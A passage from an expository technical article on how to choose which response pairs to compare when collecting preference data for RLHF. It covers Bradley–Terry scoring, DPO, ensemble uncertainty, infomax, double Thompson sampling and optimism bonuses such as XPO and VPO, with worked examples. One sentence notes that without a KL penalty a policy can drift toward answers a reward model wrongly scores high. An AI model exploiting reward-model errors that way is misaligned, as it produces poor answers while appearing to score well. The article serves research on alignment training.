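# Exploration strategies for collecting comparison data in preference-based learning

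## What is decided when comparison data is collected?

Preference-based learning trains an agent on judgments of the form "this output is better than that one". The best-known version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that has learned to continue text into an assistant whose answers people prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparisons still cost money or try users' patience, so somebody has to decide which two outputs to compare each time. An exploration strategy is a procedure for making that decision.

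Pairs differ a good deal in how much a model can learn from them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a remark about the water in lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative in sentiment. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." reveals at most a preference about wording, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is about which sentiment is correct. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the general point that some preference data hardly changes a model's responses, while other data could improve them dramatically.

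### The query loop

A query consists of a prompt and two responses to it. A judge, which may be a person, another language model, or a simulator, chooses the better response. A reward model learns from these choices. It is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of the response's quality.

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) ran a simple version of the loop. They drew a random prompt from Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, and Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, generated a candidate pool of 100 responses. A selection rule picked two responses, the judge chose the first or the second, and the researchers stored the query and the choice, keeping the latest 3,200 comparisons. After every 32 queries, they updated the reward model on random samples from these stored comparisons and used the new version for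 the next 32 prompts.

A second reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, answered these queries in place of people. The size was deliberate, because human choices may be more complex than the agent's reward model can represent. Simulation makes it practical to run the same experiment under many rules, but the conclusions then depend on how closely the simulator's choices match people's.

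Exploration strategies differ in how they select the pair of responses to compare. Passive sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues describe as typical of RLHF systems, takes both responses from the language model without using the reward model to choose them. Active rules choose the pair using the reward model's estimates or its uncertainty.

### From choices to scores

Most work in this area assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score, r1 for the first and r2 for the second, and the judge chooses at random with a probability that depends on the gap:

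P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Suppose the first response scores 1.5 and the second 0.5. The judge prefers the first with probability about 0.73, because the gap is 1. The probability would be 0.5 if the scores were equal and about 0.95 if the gap were 3. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability, so comparisons can identify only the differences between the responses' scores.

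Fitting a reward model means running this formula backwards. For each query the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks the first response and 1.31 if the judge picks the second. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total loss over all queries. Each choice pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to 1 minus the choice's predicted probability. This strength is 0.27 for the expected choice, the first response, and 0.73 for the surprising one.

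This arithmetic also explains why a query can provide almost no information. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely an observation can determine a model's parameters. For a reward model that is linear in some features of the response, Liu, Shi and Sun give the Fisher information of a query as the product of P(1 − P) and the squared contrast between the two responses' features. The first factor is 0.25 when the odds are even and falls to about 0.05 at a gap of 3, where the answer is almost certain. A query with even odds can still provide little information if the responses have similar features. For example, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are about evenly matched, but their features barely differ, so the second factor is close to zero.

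### What the judge's next answer can and cannot settle

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the judge has no settled preference or that the model has not yet learned it. An ensemble helps distinguish the two cases. It consists of several reward models, or several output heads on one model, that start from different random weights and learn from the same choices. If every member predicts 0.5, the judge probably has no settled preference, and similar queries will return random answers. If half the members predict 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the members disagree about which response is better, and a few more choices would resolve much of that disagreement. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic uncertainty. The rest is noise in the judge's choices, which no amount of data would remove. Ensemble disagreement is only a proxy for epistemic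 uncertainty, because the members can all make the same wrong prediction.

Noise can be large. When Dwaracherla and colleagues put the same query to their simulated judge twice, it returned the same label with an average probability of about 0.62, compared with 0.50 for pure guessing. The worked example above, with a gap of 1, would give 0.61, so a typical query in their experiment was about as hard to judge. They attribute most of the noise they meant to imitate to differences between raters, reasoning that one person would rarely contradict themselves on the same query. The 0.62 figure describes a simulator and doesn't measure how often people agree.

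### From scores to an agent

A reward model only scores text, and best-of-N is the least compute-intensive way to build an agent from it. The unchanged language model generates N responses to each prompt, and the agent returns the one with the highest score. At N = 1 the agent is the original language model, and as N grows its output follows the reward model more closely. Dwaracherla and colleagues used N = 100 instead of reinforcement learning, partly to save computation and partly because reinforcement learning results depend on poorly understood settings. Best-of-N cannot return an answer that the language model never generates.

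The alternative is to train the language model itself. In this context researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from a reference policy)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before preference training, the divergence (Kullback–Leibler, or KL) measures how far the probabilities have moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. Without such a penalty the policy can drift towards odd responses on which the reward model happens to be wrong, and collect high scores for poor answers. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, is also expensive, because the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout training.

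Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without a separate reward model. They began with a known result: the policy that maximizes the objective above gives each response its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

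Both responses in a query answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy serving as the reward model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy makes the chosen response twice as probable as the reference does, and the rejected response half as probable. The implied reward gap is then 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.53. Training increases this prediction by raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

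Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore provides no separate reward model for an active selection rule to use. A developer can compute scores from the policy with the formula above, or keep reward models alongside the policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did the latter in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, using an ensemble of small reward heads to select the queries and DPO or a similar method to train the policy.

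### Where the candidates come from

Developers also decide which policy generates the candidate responses. Asghari and colleagues compare three arrangements. In offline collection, the starting policy generates every response, and training begins only after all the choices have been collected. In periodic collection, developers stop after a fixed number of queries (25,600 in the paper's experiments), train a reward model and a policy from scratch on all the data so far, and use the new policy to generate the next set of responses. In online collection, they update both models slightly after each batch of 64 queries, so the candidates always come from the current policy.

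The argument for using the current policy is that it improves coverage. A reward model is reliable on responses like those it was trained on, but the policy's responses become less like them as it improves. Comparisons among early, mediocre answers may not help the reward model much in telling two good ones apart. Shorter periods help, according to Asghari and colleagues, but each extra period requires another full round of training, so they turned to small updates. Offline collection is convenient because developers can reuse a public dataset, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and don't need a judge available during training.

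Where the candidates come from and how two of them are picked for comparison are separate decisions. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed, so the candidates always came from the same distribution, and their active rules used the latest reward model to pick two of them. An experiment that switches from offline passive sampling to online active selection changes both decisions at once.

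### How good is the finished agent?

The usual metric is the win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the agent's response to that of a fixed opponent. A win rate of 0.5 means the agent is no better than its opponent. Dwaracherla and colleagues computed it on 2,048 held-out prompts, with plain Gemini Nano as the opponent. They averaged the simulator's probabilities directly. If they had instead drawn one simulated choice per prompt and counted wins, the standard error near 0.5 would have been about 1.1 percentage points, enough to hide a small difference between two rules.

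A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent and the judge. Asghari and colleagues measured win rates against their own starting model on 1,000 prompts, while Liu, Chen and colleagues measured them against the reference responses of a summarization dataset, so a win rate of 0.7 in one paper is not equivalent to 0.7 in the other. Win rates have other pitfalls, which matter most when the aim is to compare rules.

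### Good answers now or a good agent later

Every query requires a choice between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits what it has learned by showing the two responses it currently rates highest, but if it always does this, it may never learn that it has underrated another response. It can explore by showing responses whose quality it is uncertain about, though many of them will turn out to be poor.

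The formal setting is the contextual dueling bandit. The word "bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler must find the best of several levers by pulling them. In a dueling bandit, the learner pulls two levers and finds out only which did better. In a contextual bandit, the best lever depends on something the learner observes first. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) had web search in mind, where the context is the user's search and the levers are alternative rankings of the results. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the levers are the responses.

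"Best" may have no clear meaning when all the evidence is relative. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dudík and colleagues therefore aim for a von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly randomized, that wins at least half its duels on average against any other policy. In this example, that policy would pick each response a third of the time. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles by assuming that each response has a score on a single scale, which is convenient but not obviously true of a population of raters.

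Liu and colleagues define a query's regret relative to the best response. They take the probability that the best response would beat the first one shown, add the probability that it would beat the second, and subtract 1. If the best response scores 2 and the query shows responses that score 1.5 and 0.5, the regret is 0.62 + 0.82 − 1, or 0.44. A query that shows two responses as good as the best has no regret, though the learner may gain almost no information from it.

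A learner can try to keep total regret low over all its queries, or it can try to end up with a good policy and disregard what it showed along the way. Dudík and colleagues treat these as distinct learning problems, and Liu, Chen and colleagues match each to a way of running a language model. A company that asks its own users to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation has to care about regret, because the user came for a good answer. A company that pays annotators can ignore it, because the fee is the same for bad answers as for good ones and no customer reads them. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) also separates a learning phase from a deployment phase, and its queries serve performance in deployment. When only the finished agent reaches users, final quality is the sensible aim, and the number of labels is the main cost of the data.

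The best rule can depend on which of the two aims it is judged by. Liu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which two responses to show. The first picks the most uncertain pair, the second picks two responses that might each be the best, and a hybrid picks one response that might be the best and pairs it with the response whose comparison against it is most uncertain. The second rule showed the best responses during training and the first showed the worst, but the hybrid produced the best final policy, followed by the first rule and then the second. They suggest that DPO learns little from two responses of similarly high quality. Dwaracherla and colleagues also judged their agents by final quality, but got their best results from double Thompson sampling, which likewise picks two responses that might each be the best. Their agent used best-of-N with a fixed language model, so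 it avoided the weak DPO updates that may have held this kind of rule back in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

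## How does each rule choose the two responses?

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules: passive sampling, Boltzmann exploration, infomax and double Thompson sampling. Each takes a prompt and a language model and returns two different responses. Boltzmann exploration also needs a reward model that gives every response a single score. Infomax and double Thompson sampling use uncertainty to choose responses, so they need a reward model that can give several plausible scores to the same response.

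The four rules can choose very different pairs of responses. For example, suppose the candidate pool holds five responses, and the comparisons collected so far leave four reward functions equally likely.

| Response | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| C | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
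| D | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| E | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −0.75 |

A and B are good under every function, but their order is uncertain. C and D are worse than A and B under every function, and their order is very uncertain. E is the best response under function 1 but poor under the other three. A is best under function 2, and B is best under functions 3 and 4.

### Passive sampling

Passive sampling has two steps:

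1. Draw one response from the language model.
2. Draw another, and keep redrawing until it differs from the first.

The only settings are those of the language model itself. They matter because a model that always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) would produce the same response every time. Asghari and colleagues collected comparisons with "top-5" sampling, which draws each token from the five most probable ones. When they measured win rates, they always took the most probable token instead.

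If the language model generates the five responses in the example equally often, each of the ten possible pairs has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the judge. E appears in 40% of queries. Seven of the ten pairs include C or D, so most queries contain at least one response that cannot be the best. Random selection from a candidate pool gives the same odds.

The rule has two practical advantages. With a fixed language model, no query depends on an earlier answer, so a developer can send out all the queries at once. A badly wrong reward model also can't distort the data, because the rule doesn't use one.

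### Boltzmann exploration

Boltzmann exploration favours responses that already score well. Its two settings are the number of candidates, N, and a temperature, τ.

1. The language model generates N candidates.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. Each candidate receives a weight of exp(score / τ), and dividing by the total weight turns these into probabilities.
4. The rule draws two candidates with these probabilities, without replacement.

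The temperature controls how much the scores matter. At a very high temperature, all the weights are nearly equal, and the rule becomes random selection from the pool. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on the top scores, and the rule becomes greedy, comparing the two responses that the reward model rates highest. At a temperature of 1, the ratio of response A's chance of being drawn first to response B's equals the odds, under the Bradley–Terry model, that the judge would prefer A to B.

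In the example, suppose the reward model's single score for each response is the average in the last column. At a temperature of 0.1, the rule picks A and B almost every time, and E appears in about two of every 100 billion queries. At a temperature of 1, it picks A and B in 80% of queries, while E appears in about 10% and C and D in about 5% each. Raising the temperature makes E more likely only because it makes low-scoring responses more likely in general. The rule would pick a response that is certain to be worth −0.75 just as often as it picks E.

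The right temperature also depends on the size of the pool. Suppose one response scores 3 points more than 99 others with equal scores. At a temperature of 1, its weight is about 20 times that of any other response, but its chance of being drawn first is only 17% because the other 99 have more weight combined. At 0.1, it is practically certain to be drawn first. This may partly explain why low temperatures worked best for Dwaracherla and colleagues, who used pools of 100 and tried temperatures from 0 to 1,000. Very high temperatures performed about as well as passive sampling, as expected from the formula.

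The researchers also tried a variant that takes the top-scoring response first and uses the Boltzmann formula only to draw its opponent. At a low temperature, this variant is the same as the greedy rule. At a high temperature, it becomes "greedy-uniform", which compares the current favourite with a random opponent. In the example, greedy-uniform would take A or B first and draw E as the opponent a quarter of the time. Once both were tuned, the variant did no better than ordinary Boltzmann exploration. The researchers conclude that Boltzmann exploration selects about as well as possible from single scores. Their sweep supports that for rules of this family, but it used only one dataset and one small reward model. It doesn't rule out a better rule that uses single scores differently, for instance by counting how often the judge has already seen similar responses.

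### How a reward model represents its own uncertainty

An ordinary reward model cannot distinguish E from a response that is certainly mediocre. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to add this ability. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index, alongside the prompt and the response. Each value of the index gives a reward function that can score any response. The variation in a response's score across index values represents epistemic uncertainty. In the example, the index would be the function's number, from 1 to 4.

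The simplest epistemic neural network is an ensemble, in which the index selects the member to use. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. All ten took as input the same embedding, the list of numbers with which Gemini Nano's last layer represents the prompt and response. The researchers kept Gemini Nano's weights fixed, so adding a member took little extra computation. Performance improved as the ensemble grew to about ten members, then levelled off.

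Members that learn from the same choices may all converge on the same function, so their predictions no longer differ. Dwaracherla and colleagues counteract this with a penalty that pulls each member towards its own random starting weights. They reduce the penalty as comparisons accumulate, so the data gradually outweighs the random start.

Asghari and colleagues instead make each of their 100 ensemble members the sum of two networks, a random "prior" network that never changes and another that learns. The learning network can offset the fixed one on responses like those the judge has already compared, so the members' outputs become similar there. Their outputs still differ on unfamiliar responses because the fixed networks differ. These extra networks add well under 5% to the size of a model with about nine billion parameters.

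Osband and colleagues propose an alternative to an ensemble called the epinet, a small network that takes the main network's internal features and a randomly drawn index as input, and adds a correction to the main network's output. On the image-recognition dataset ImageNet, an epinet represented uncertainty better than an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. Osband and colleagues also discuss leaving out a random part of the data for each index value, which can help when labels are noisy and some inputs are noisier than others, as in preference data. Dwaracherla and colleagues, who use a plain ensemble, suggest better architectures as future work.

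### Testing whether the disagreement is real

Disagreement among members is useful only if it shows where more data would help. Ordinary log-loss, the cross-entropy loss averaged over separate queries, cannot test whether it does. For example, on a query that compares C with D, functions 1 and 3 give a probability of 0.95 that the judge prefers C, and functions 2 and 4 give 0.05, for an average of 0.5. A plain reward model that gives C and D equal scores also predicts 0.5. Both predictions have a log-loss of 0.69 whichever response the judge chooses.

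The difference appears when the judge answers the same query ten times. The plain model treats the answers as independent coin flips, so it gives any sequence of ten a probability of 0.5 to the power of 10, and its joint log-loss is 6.9. The ensemble calculates the probability of the whole sequence under each of its four functions and averages the results. If function 1 is true, nearly all the answers will be C, and the ensemble's joint log-loss will average about 2.6, because the early answers show which functions are wrong and the later ones are then easy to predict. If the judge is indifferent between C and D, the ensemble's joint log-loss averages about 12.3, well above the plain model's 6.9. The measure therefore rewards disagreement that data can resolve and penalises disagreement about noise.

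Osband and colleagues prove that a model with a low ordinary log-loss can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, while a low enough joint log-loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

The repetition is essential, as Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* using the example of a large bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. A tester who tosses a few coins picked at random will almost never toss the same one twice, so a predictor that cannot learn from earlier tosses does as well as one that can. In a simple classification problem with five or more input dimensions, even 10,000 random test inputs did not show a twofold difference in performance between an ideal predictor and one that always predicted 0.5.

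Their solution, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs at random and builds the whole test from repeats of those two. Ten draws were enough to separate the same predictors. Repeating a single input would not work, because a predictor could then score perfectly by assuming that all coins share one unknown bias. Such a predictor learns from repetition but cannot tell coins apart, so it is useless for choosing between them.

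Dwaracherla and colleagues applied this test to reward models trained on 40,000 queries, with queries in place of coins. The single network and the ensemble had similar ordinary log-loss, but the ensemble's dyadic joint log-loss was much lower. This is good evidence that the members' disagreement carried information about the judge, but weaker evidence that it did so among the few strongest of 100 candidates, where it matters most for selection, because the test draws its queries at random.

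### Infomax

Infomax chooses the two responses for which the ensemble disagrees most about which is better. Its settings are the number of candidate responses, N, and the number of index values, M, which Dwaracherla and colleagues set to 30.

1. The language model generates N candidates.
2. The rule draws M values of the epistemic index.
3. The reward model scores every candidate under every index value.
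4. For each pair and each index value, the rule computes the probability that the judge prefers the first response.
5. For each pair, it computes the variance of this probability across the index values.
6. It returns the pair with the largest variance.

A pool of 100 responses contains 4,950 pairs, but the reward model has to score only the 100 responses, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. With 30 draws from ten ensemble members, most members come up several times.

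Step 4 of the algorithm in Dwaracherla and colleagues' paper contains a small error. It divides one raw reward by the sum of the two, which is not a probability when rewards can be negative. In the example, A against C under function 2 would give 2 / (2 − 3), or −2, and A against E would require dividing by zero. The correct expression is the Bradley–Terry probability, which uses exp(reward) in place of each raw reward and matches the loss function in the same paper. Asghari and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier paper, give the exponential form.

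With this correction, the preference probabilities for C against D are 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, and their sample variance is 0.27. For A against B they are 0.62, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.38, with a variance of 0.02. No other pair has a variance above 0.20, so infomax picks C and D, although neither is the best response under any of the four functions.

If the judge prefers C to D, functions 1 and 3 become 20 times as likely as functions 2 and 4. Under these new probabilities, the variance for C against D falls to about 0.04, so infomax would compare C with E next instead of repeating the same question. A neural ensemble reaches a similar result, but training adjusts every member instead of reweighting the members.

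The variance stands in for an older measure, mutual information, which gives the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function once the answer is known. Houlsby and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed how to compute it from predicted outcomes alone and described it as seeking the question on which plausible models disagree most. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies it to a single pairwise choice:

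mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for a fair coin. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that a query scores highly only if the first term is large and the second small, which means the answer is hard to predict overall but each plausible function predicts it confidently. C against D scores 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits. A against B scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 bits because every function predicts nearly even odds.

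If P(1 − P) replaces entropy as the measure of unpredictability, the same subtraction gives the variance of P across the functions. For C against D, this is 0.25 − 0.045, or 0.205. The figure of 0.27 comes from dividing by M − 1, as the algorithm does, instead of by M. The two measures usually rank pairs in a similar order. In the example, they agree on the top three pairs, C–D, D–E and B–E, but swap the next two. Variance is relatively lower for a pair when the average prediction is close to 0 or 1.

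The idea of choosing data for its expected information is much older than language models. MacKay (1992) developed it for neural networks in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, building on statistical work from the 1950s. He noted that such objectives do not depend on the decisions that people will later make with the data. This helps a scientist who doesn't yet know how the measurements will be used. It also explains why infomax selects C and D, because a fact about two poor responses counts as much as a fact about two good ones. MacKay also had reservations about assuming that the true function is among the candidates, which he thought might be the approach's main weakness. The assumption is unlikely to hold for an ensemble of ten small networks, since none of them is likely to match a human judge exactly.

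In robotics, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a related rule in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They asked people to compare the behaviour of simulated cars, and chose each query to rule out as much as possible of the space of reward functions. They found that this learned the desired reward faster than non-active methods. If the judge never made a mistake, comparing A with B would eliminate two of the four functions in the example, as many as comparing C with D. But a Bradley–Terry judge sometimes makes mistakes, so an answer about A and B only makes two of the functions somewhat less likely.

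Infomax scores each query separately, but Dwaracherla and colleagues sent the judge a batch of 32 queries between updates. If two prompts in a batch involve the same uncertainty, both queries score highly, even though the judge's second answer adds little to the first. Choosing prompts at random makes close duplicates less common but does not rule them out.

High variance can also arise before the reward model has learned anything. Asghari and colleagues illustrate infomax with an untrained ensemble and a question about the main reason for a 1933 US order on gold. The lowest-variance pair consists of two nearly identical sentences. In the highest-variance pair, both responses give the same reason, but one supports it with a list of background points and the other with quotations from the article. At this stage the ensemble can only detect differences between the texts' embeddings, which a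 judge may not care about. It has to learn which differences matter from the choices collected later.

### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, deals with uncertainty by acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. The learner draws a plausible reward function and takes the option that is best under it. An option that is probably the best comes up often, and one with a small chance of being the best comes up occasionally. Double Thompson sampling does this twice to get a pair:

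1. The language model generates N candidates.
2. The rule draws an index value and takes the response with the highest reward under it.
3. It draws another index value and takes the best response under that one.
4. If the two responses are the same, it repeats step 3 until they differ.
5. After K failed attempts, it picks the second response uniformly from the pool.

Dwaracherla and colleagues set K to 30. In the example, the first response is A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.5 and E with probability 0.25. If the first response is B, the redrawing in step 4 makes the second equally likely to be A or E. If the first is A, the second is B two times in three and E otherwise. Across all cases, the rule compares A with B in 42% of queries, B with E in 42%, and A with E in 17%. E therefore appears in 58% of queries, although only one function in four ranks it first. C and D never appear,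 because no function ranks either of them first.

| Pair | Random selection | Boltzmann, τ = 0.1 | Variance used by infomax | Double Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10% | almost 100% | 0.02 | 42% |
| B–E | 10% | almost 0% | 0.16 | 42% |
| A–E | 10% | almost 0% | 0.12 | 17% |
| C–D | 10% | almost 0% | 0.27 (always chosen) | 0% |
| D–E | 10% | almost 0% | 0.20 | 0% |
| C–E | 10% | almost 0% | 0.13 | 0% |
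| A or B with C or D (four pairs) | 10% each | almost 0% | 0.01 each | 0% |

The fallback in step 5 matters once all ten ensemble members rank the same response first. Redrawing then can't produce a different response, so the rule pairs the top-ranked response with a random opponent, which makes it the same as the greedy-uniform rule. The members may share a mistake, and the random opponents give the data some chance of exposing it. If one of the ten still ranks a different response first, 30 attempts will find that response about 96% of the time.

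The name and basic idea come from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016), but that algorithm assumes a fixed set of options and keeps a record of wins and losses for every pair. To choose the first option, it draws a plausible win probability for each pair from these records and picks the option that beats the most others. For the second, it draws new probabilities and picks the option most likely to beat the first. A language model generates new responses to each prompt, so most pairs have no record. A reward model estimates their win probabilities by generalising from similar text.

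Under the Bradley–Terry model, both of Wu and Liu's steps select the highest-scoring response, because that response beats the most others and is also the most likely to beat any given opponent. Dwaracherla and colleagues can therefore take the top response under each of two sampled reward functions.

Wu and Liu also use confidence bounds to exclude options that are unlikely to be the winner. They describe a case in which the true winner beats each rival only 50.1% of the time, while another option loses narrowly to the winner but always beats everything else. Random draws alone would keep favouring this second option, but the bounds eventually eliminate it. This pattern cannot occur when every response has a score on a single scale, so a rule built on the Bradley–Terry model has less need for the bounds, though it may still need them if human preferences don't fit a single scale.

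The two versions also differ in whether an option can be compared with itself. Wu and Liu allow this because they want low regret during learning, and comparing the winner with itself adds no regret. But such a comparison yields no information, which is a good reason to forbid it when collecting training data, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do.

Dwaracherla and colleagues followed one prompt through training to show what uncertainty estimates add. Their simulated judge preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 queries, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration predicted that the judge would prefer the other response. The ensemble trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes made the same mistake, but the upper end of its uncertainty range for the correct response stayed above 50%, and its prediction eventually became correct. A single prompt with a nearly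 even preference illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it helps. Likewise, in the example, double Thompson sampling keeps testing E as long as one plausible function ranks it first, while low-temperature Boltzmann exploration drops E as soon as its average score falls behind.

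## What does an exploration bonus in the training objective do?

Every rule in the previous section picks from responses that the language model has already generated. If the model generates a good response once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 100 contains it about 1% of the time, and no selection rule can help in the other 99%. An exploration bonus instead changes the training objective so that the model generates responses of uncertain value more often. The judge then usually compares two new responses without further selection.

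### How a bonus shifts the policy

The generic objective adds one term to the usual RLHF objective:

average of (estimated reward + c × uncertainty) − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

The coefficient c sets how many points of reward a unit of uncertainty is worth. The best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with c × uncertainty added to the reward. For two responses, A and B, this gives

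odds of B over A = reference odds × exp(reward gap / β) × exp(c × uncertainty gap / β)

Both gaps are B's value minus A's. Suppose the reference policy generates B once in 10,000 attempts, the estimated rewards are equal, c is 1, β is 0.1, and B's uncertainty is 0.8 higher. The last factor is exp(8), or about 2,980, so the new policy generates B 23% of the time. If further choices shrink the uncertainty gap to 0.1 and leave the estimated rewards equal, that share falls to 0.03%. If they instead raise B's estimated reward to one point above A's, the share rises to 69% even without the bonus.

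Only the difference in uncertainty between responses matters, because an equal bonus for every response cancels out. The KL penalty also limits the bonus's effect. At a β of 1, the same bonus would raise B's probability only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

Such bonuses apply optimism in the face of uncertainty, an idea used in bandit research since the 1980s. The learner acts as if each option were as good as the data still allow. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain that this works because the learner either earns a high reward or, if the optimistic view is wrong, collects data that help correct it. RUNE, a 2022 method for simulated robots, applied the idea to preference learning by adding the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to the robot's reward. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) includes a version for judges who return a noisy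 score instead of a choice. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that setting c to zero gives greedy sampling.

The uncertainty term is hard to compute for large language models because nobody has a reliable way to construct confidence intervals for such large networks. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a bonus that needs no explicit uncertainty estimate. Xie and colleagues independently proposed a similar bonus at about the same time.

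### Exploratory preference optimization

Xie and colleagues first prove that passive sampling can fail. Their example has two responses, and the reference policy rarely generates the better one. With constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for ½ × exp(1 / (8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds at a β of 0.02 and 134,000 at 0.01. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range of β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The proof uses an unfavourable reference policy, so it doesn't establish how often passive sampling fails in practice.

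In exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the current policy generates one response to each prompt and the reference policy generates the other. After the judge chooses, the next policy π is the one that minimizes

α × sum of ln π(reference response) − sum of ln σ(β ln [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Here σ turns a reward gap into a Bradley–Terry probability, and the second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum is the bonus, which penalizes high probability on every response sampled so far from the reference policy, whether or not the judge preferred it. Since probabilities sum to one, this pushes the policy to put more probability on other responses. The weight α sets the strength of the bonus, and at zero the method is almost the same as online DPO.

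The bonus is linked to optimism through the prompt-only term in DPO's reward formula. For the best policy, this term is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. If the reward of a reference response is fixed, the term is larger when the policy gives that response a lower probability. Among policies that fit the judge's choices about equally well, the bonus therefore favours those that imply better answers are still available.

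With two possible responses, A and B, the penalty can make the common one even more common. If the reference policy generates A 99% of the time, the average penalty is α × (0.99 ln π(A) + 0.01 ln π(B)). This is highest when the policy equals the reference and falls as the policy moves away in either direction. If the limit on how far the policy may move is generous, the penalty is lowest for a policy that nearly always generates B, as optimism requires. But training moves in small steps, and if the policy starts out generating A 99.5% of the time, those steps reduce the penalty by making A even more common. The guarantee for XPO assumes that training finds the overall minimum. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is non-convex, which means it can have several low points, and expect it to become harder to optimize as β shrinks.

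Their guarantee also assumes Bradley–Terry choices, a policy class that contains the best policy, and a limit on the ratio between any policy's probabilities and the reference's. After T rounds, the shortfall from the best objective is then at most proportional to

exp(2R) × √(C / T)

apart from smaller factors. R is the range of the rewards, and C measures how well a single ideal sampling distribution could cover everything the policies in the class might generate. C doesn't depend on how good the reference policy is, which is the main advance over guarantees for passive sampling. In the two-response example it is at most 2. The weak point is the exponential factor, which is already about 22,000 when R is 5.

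### Value-incentivized preference optimization and self-exploring language models

Mei and colleagues start from the reward model instead of the policy. Their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), fits a reward function that explains the judge's choices and also has a high value, meaning that the best policy for it would score well. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so VPO requires the average reward to be zero under a chosen "calibration" policy.

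Rewriting VPO's objective in terms of the policy, as in DPO, turns the bonus into a penalty on responses that the calibration policy tends to generate. XPO's bonus is the case where the calibration policy is the reference policy. Unlike XPO, VPO draws both responses from the current policy. When no new data is coming, VPO can reverse the sign of the bonus, which makes the policy cautious about responses that the data barely covers. VPO's guarantee covers rewards that are linear in known features.

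According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), self-exploring language models (SELM), a third method from the same period, uses the same bonus as XPO in practice. The two methods differ mainly in their theory. SELM treats a whole response as one action and was introduced without a bound on the number of queries, while XPO's theory also covers token-by-token generation.

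### Can the bonus cancel itself out?

Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind these bonuses doesn't produce optimism. They propose testing whether a bonus pushes a response's probability up more strongly the less often earlier policies generated it. They use the response's probability under the reference policy as a stand-in for that frequency.

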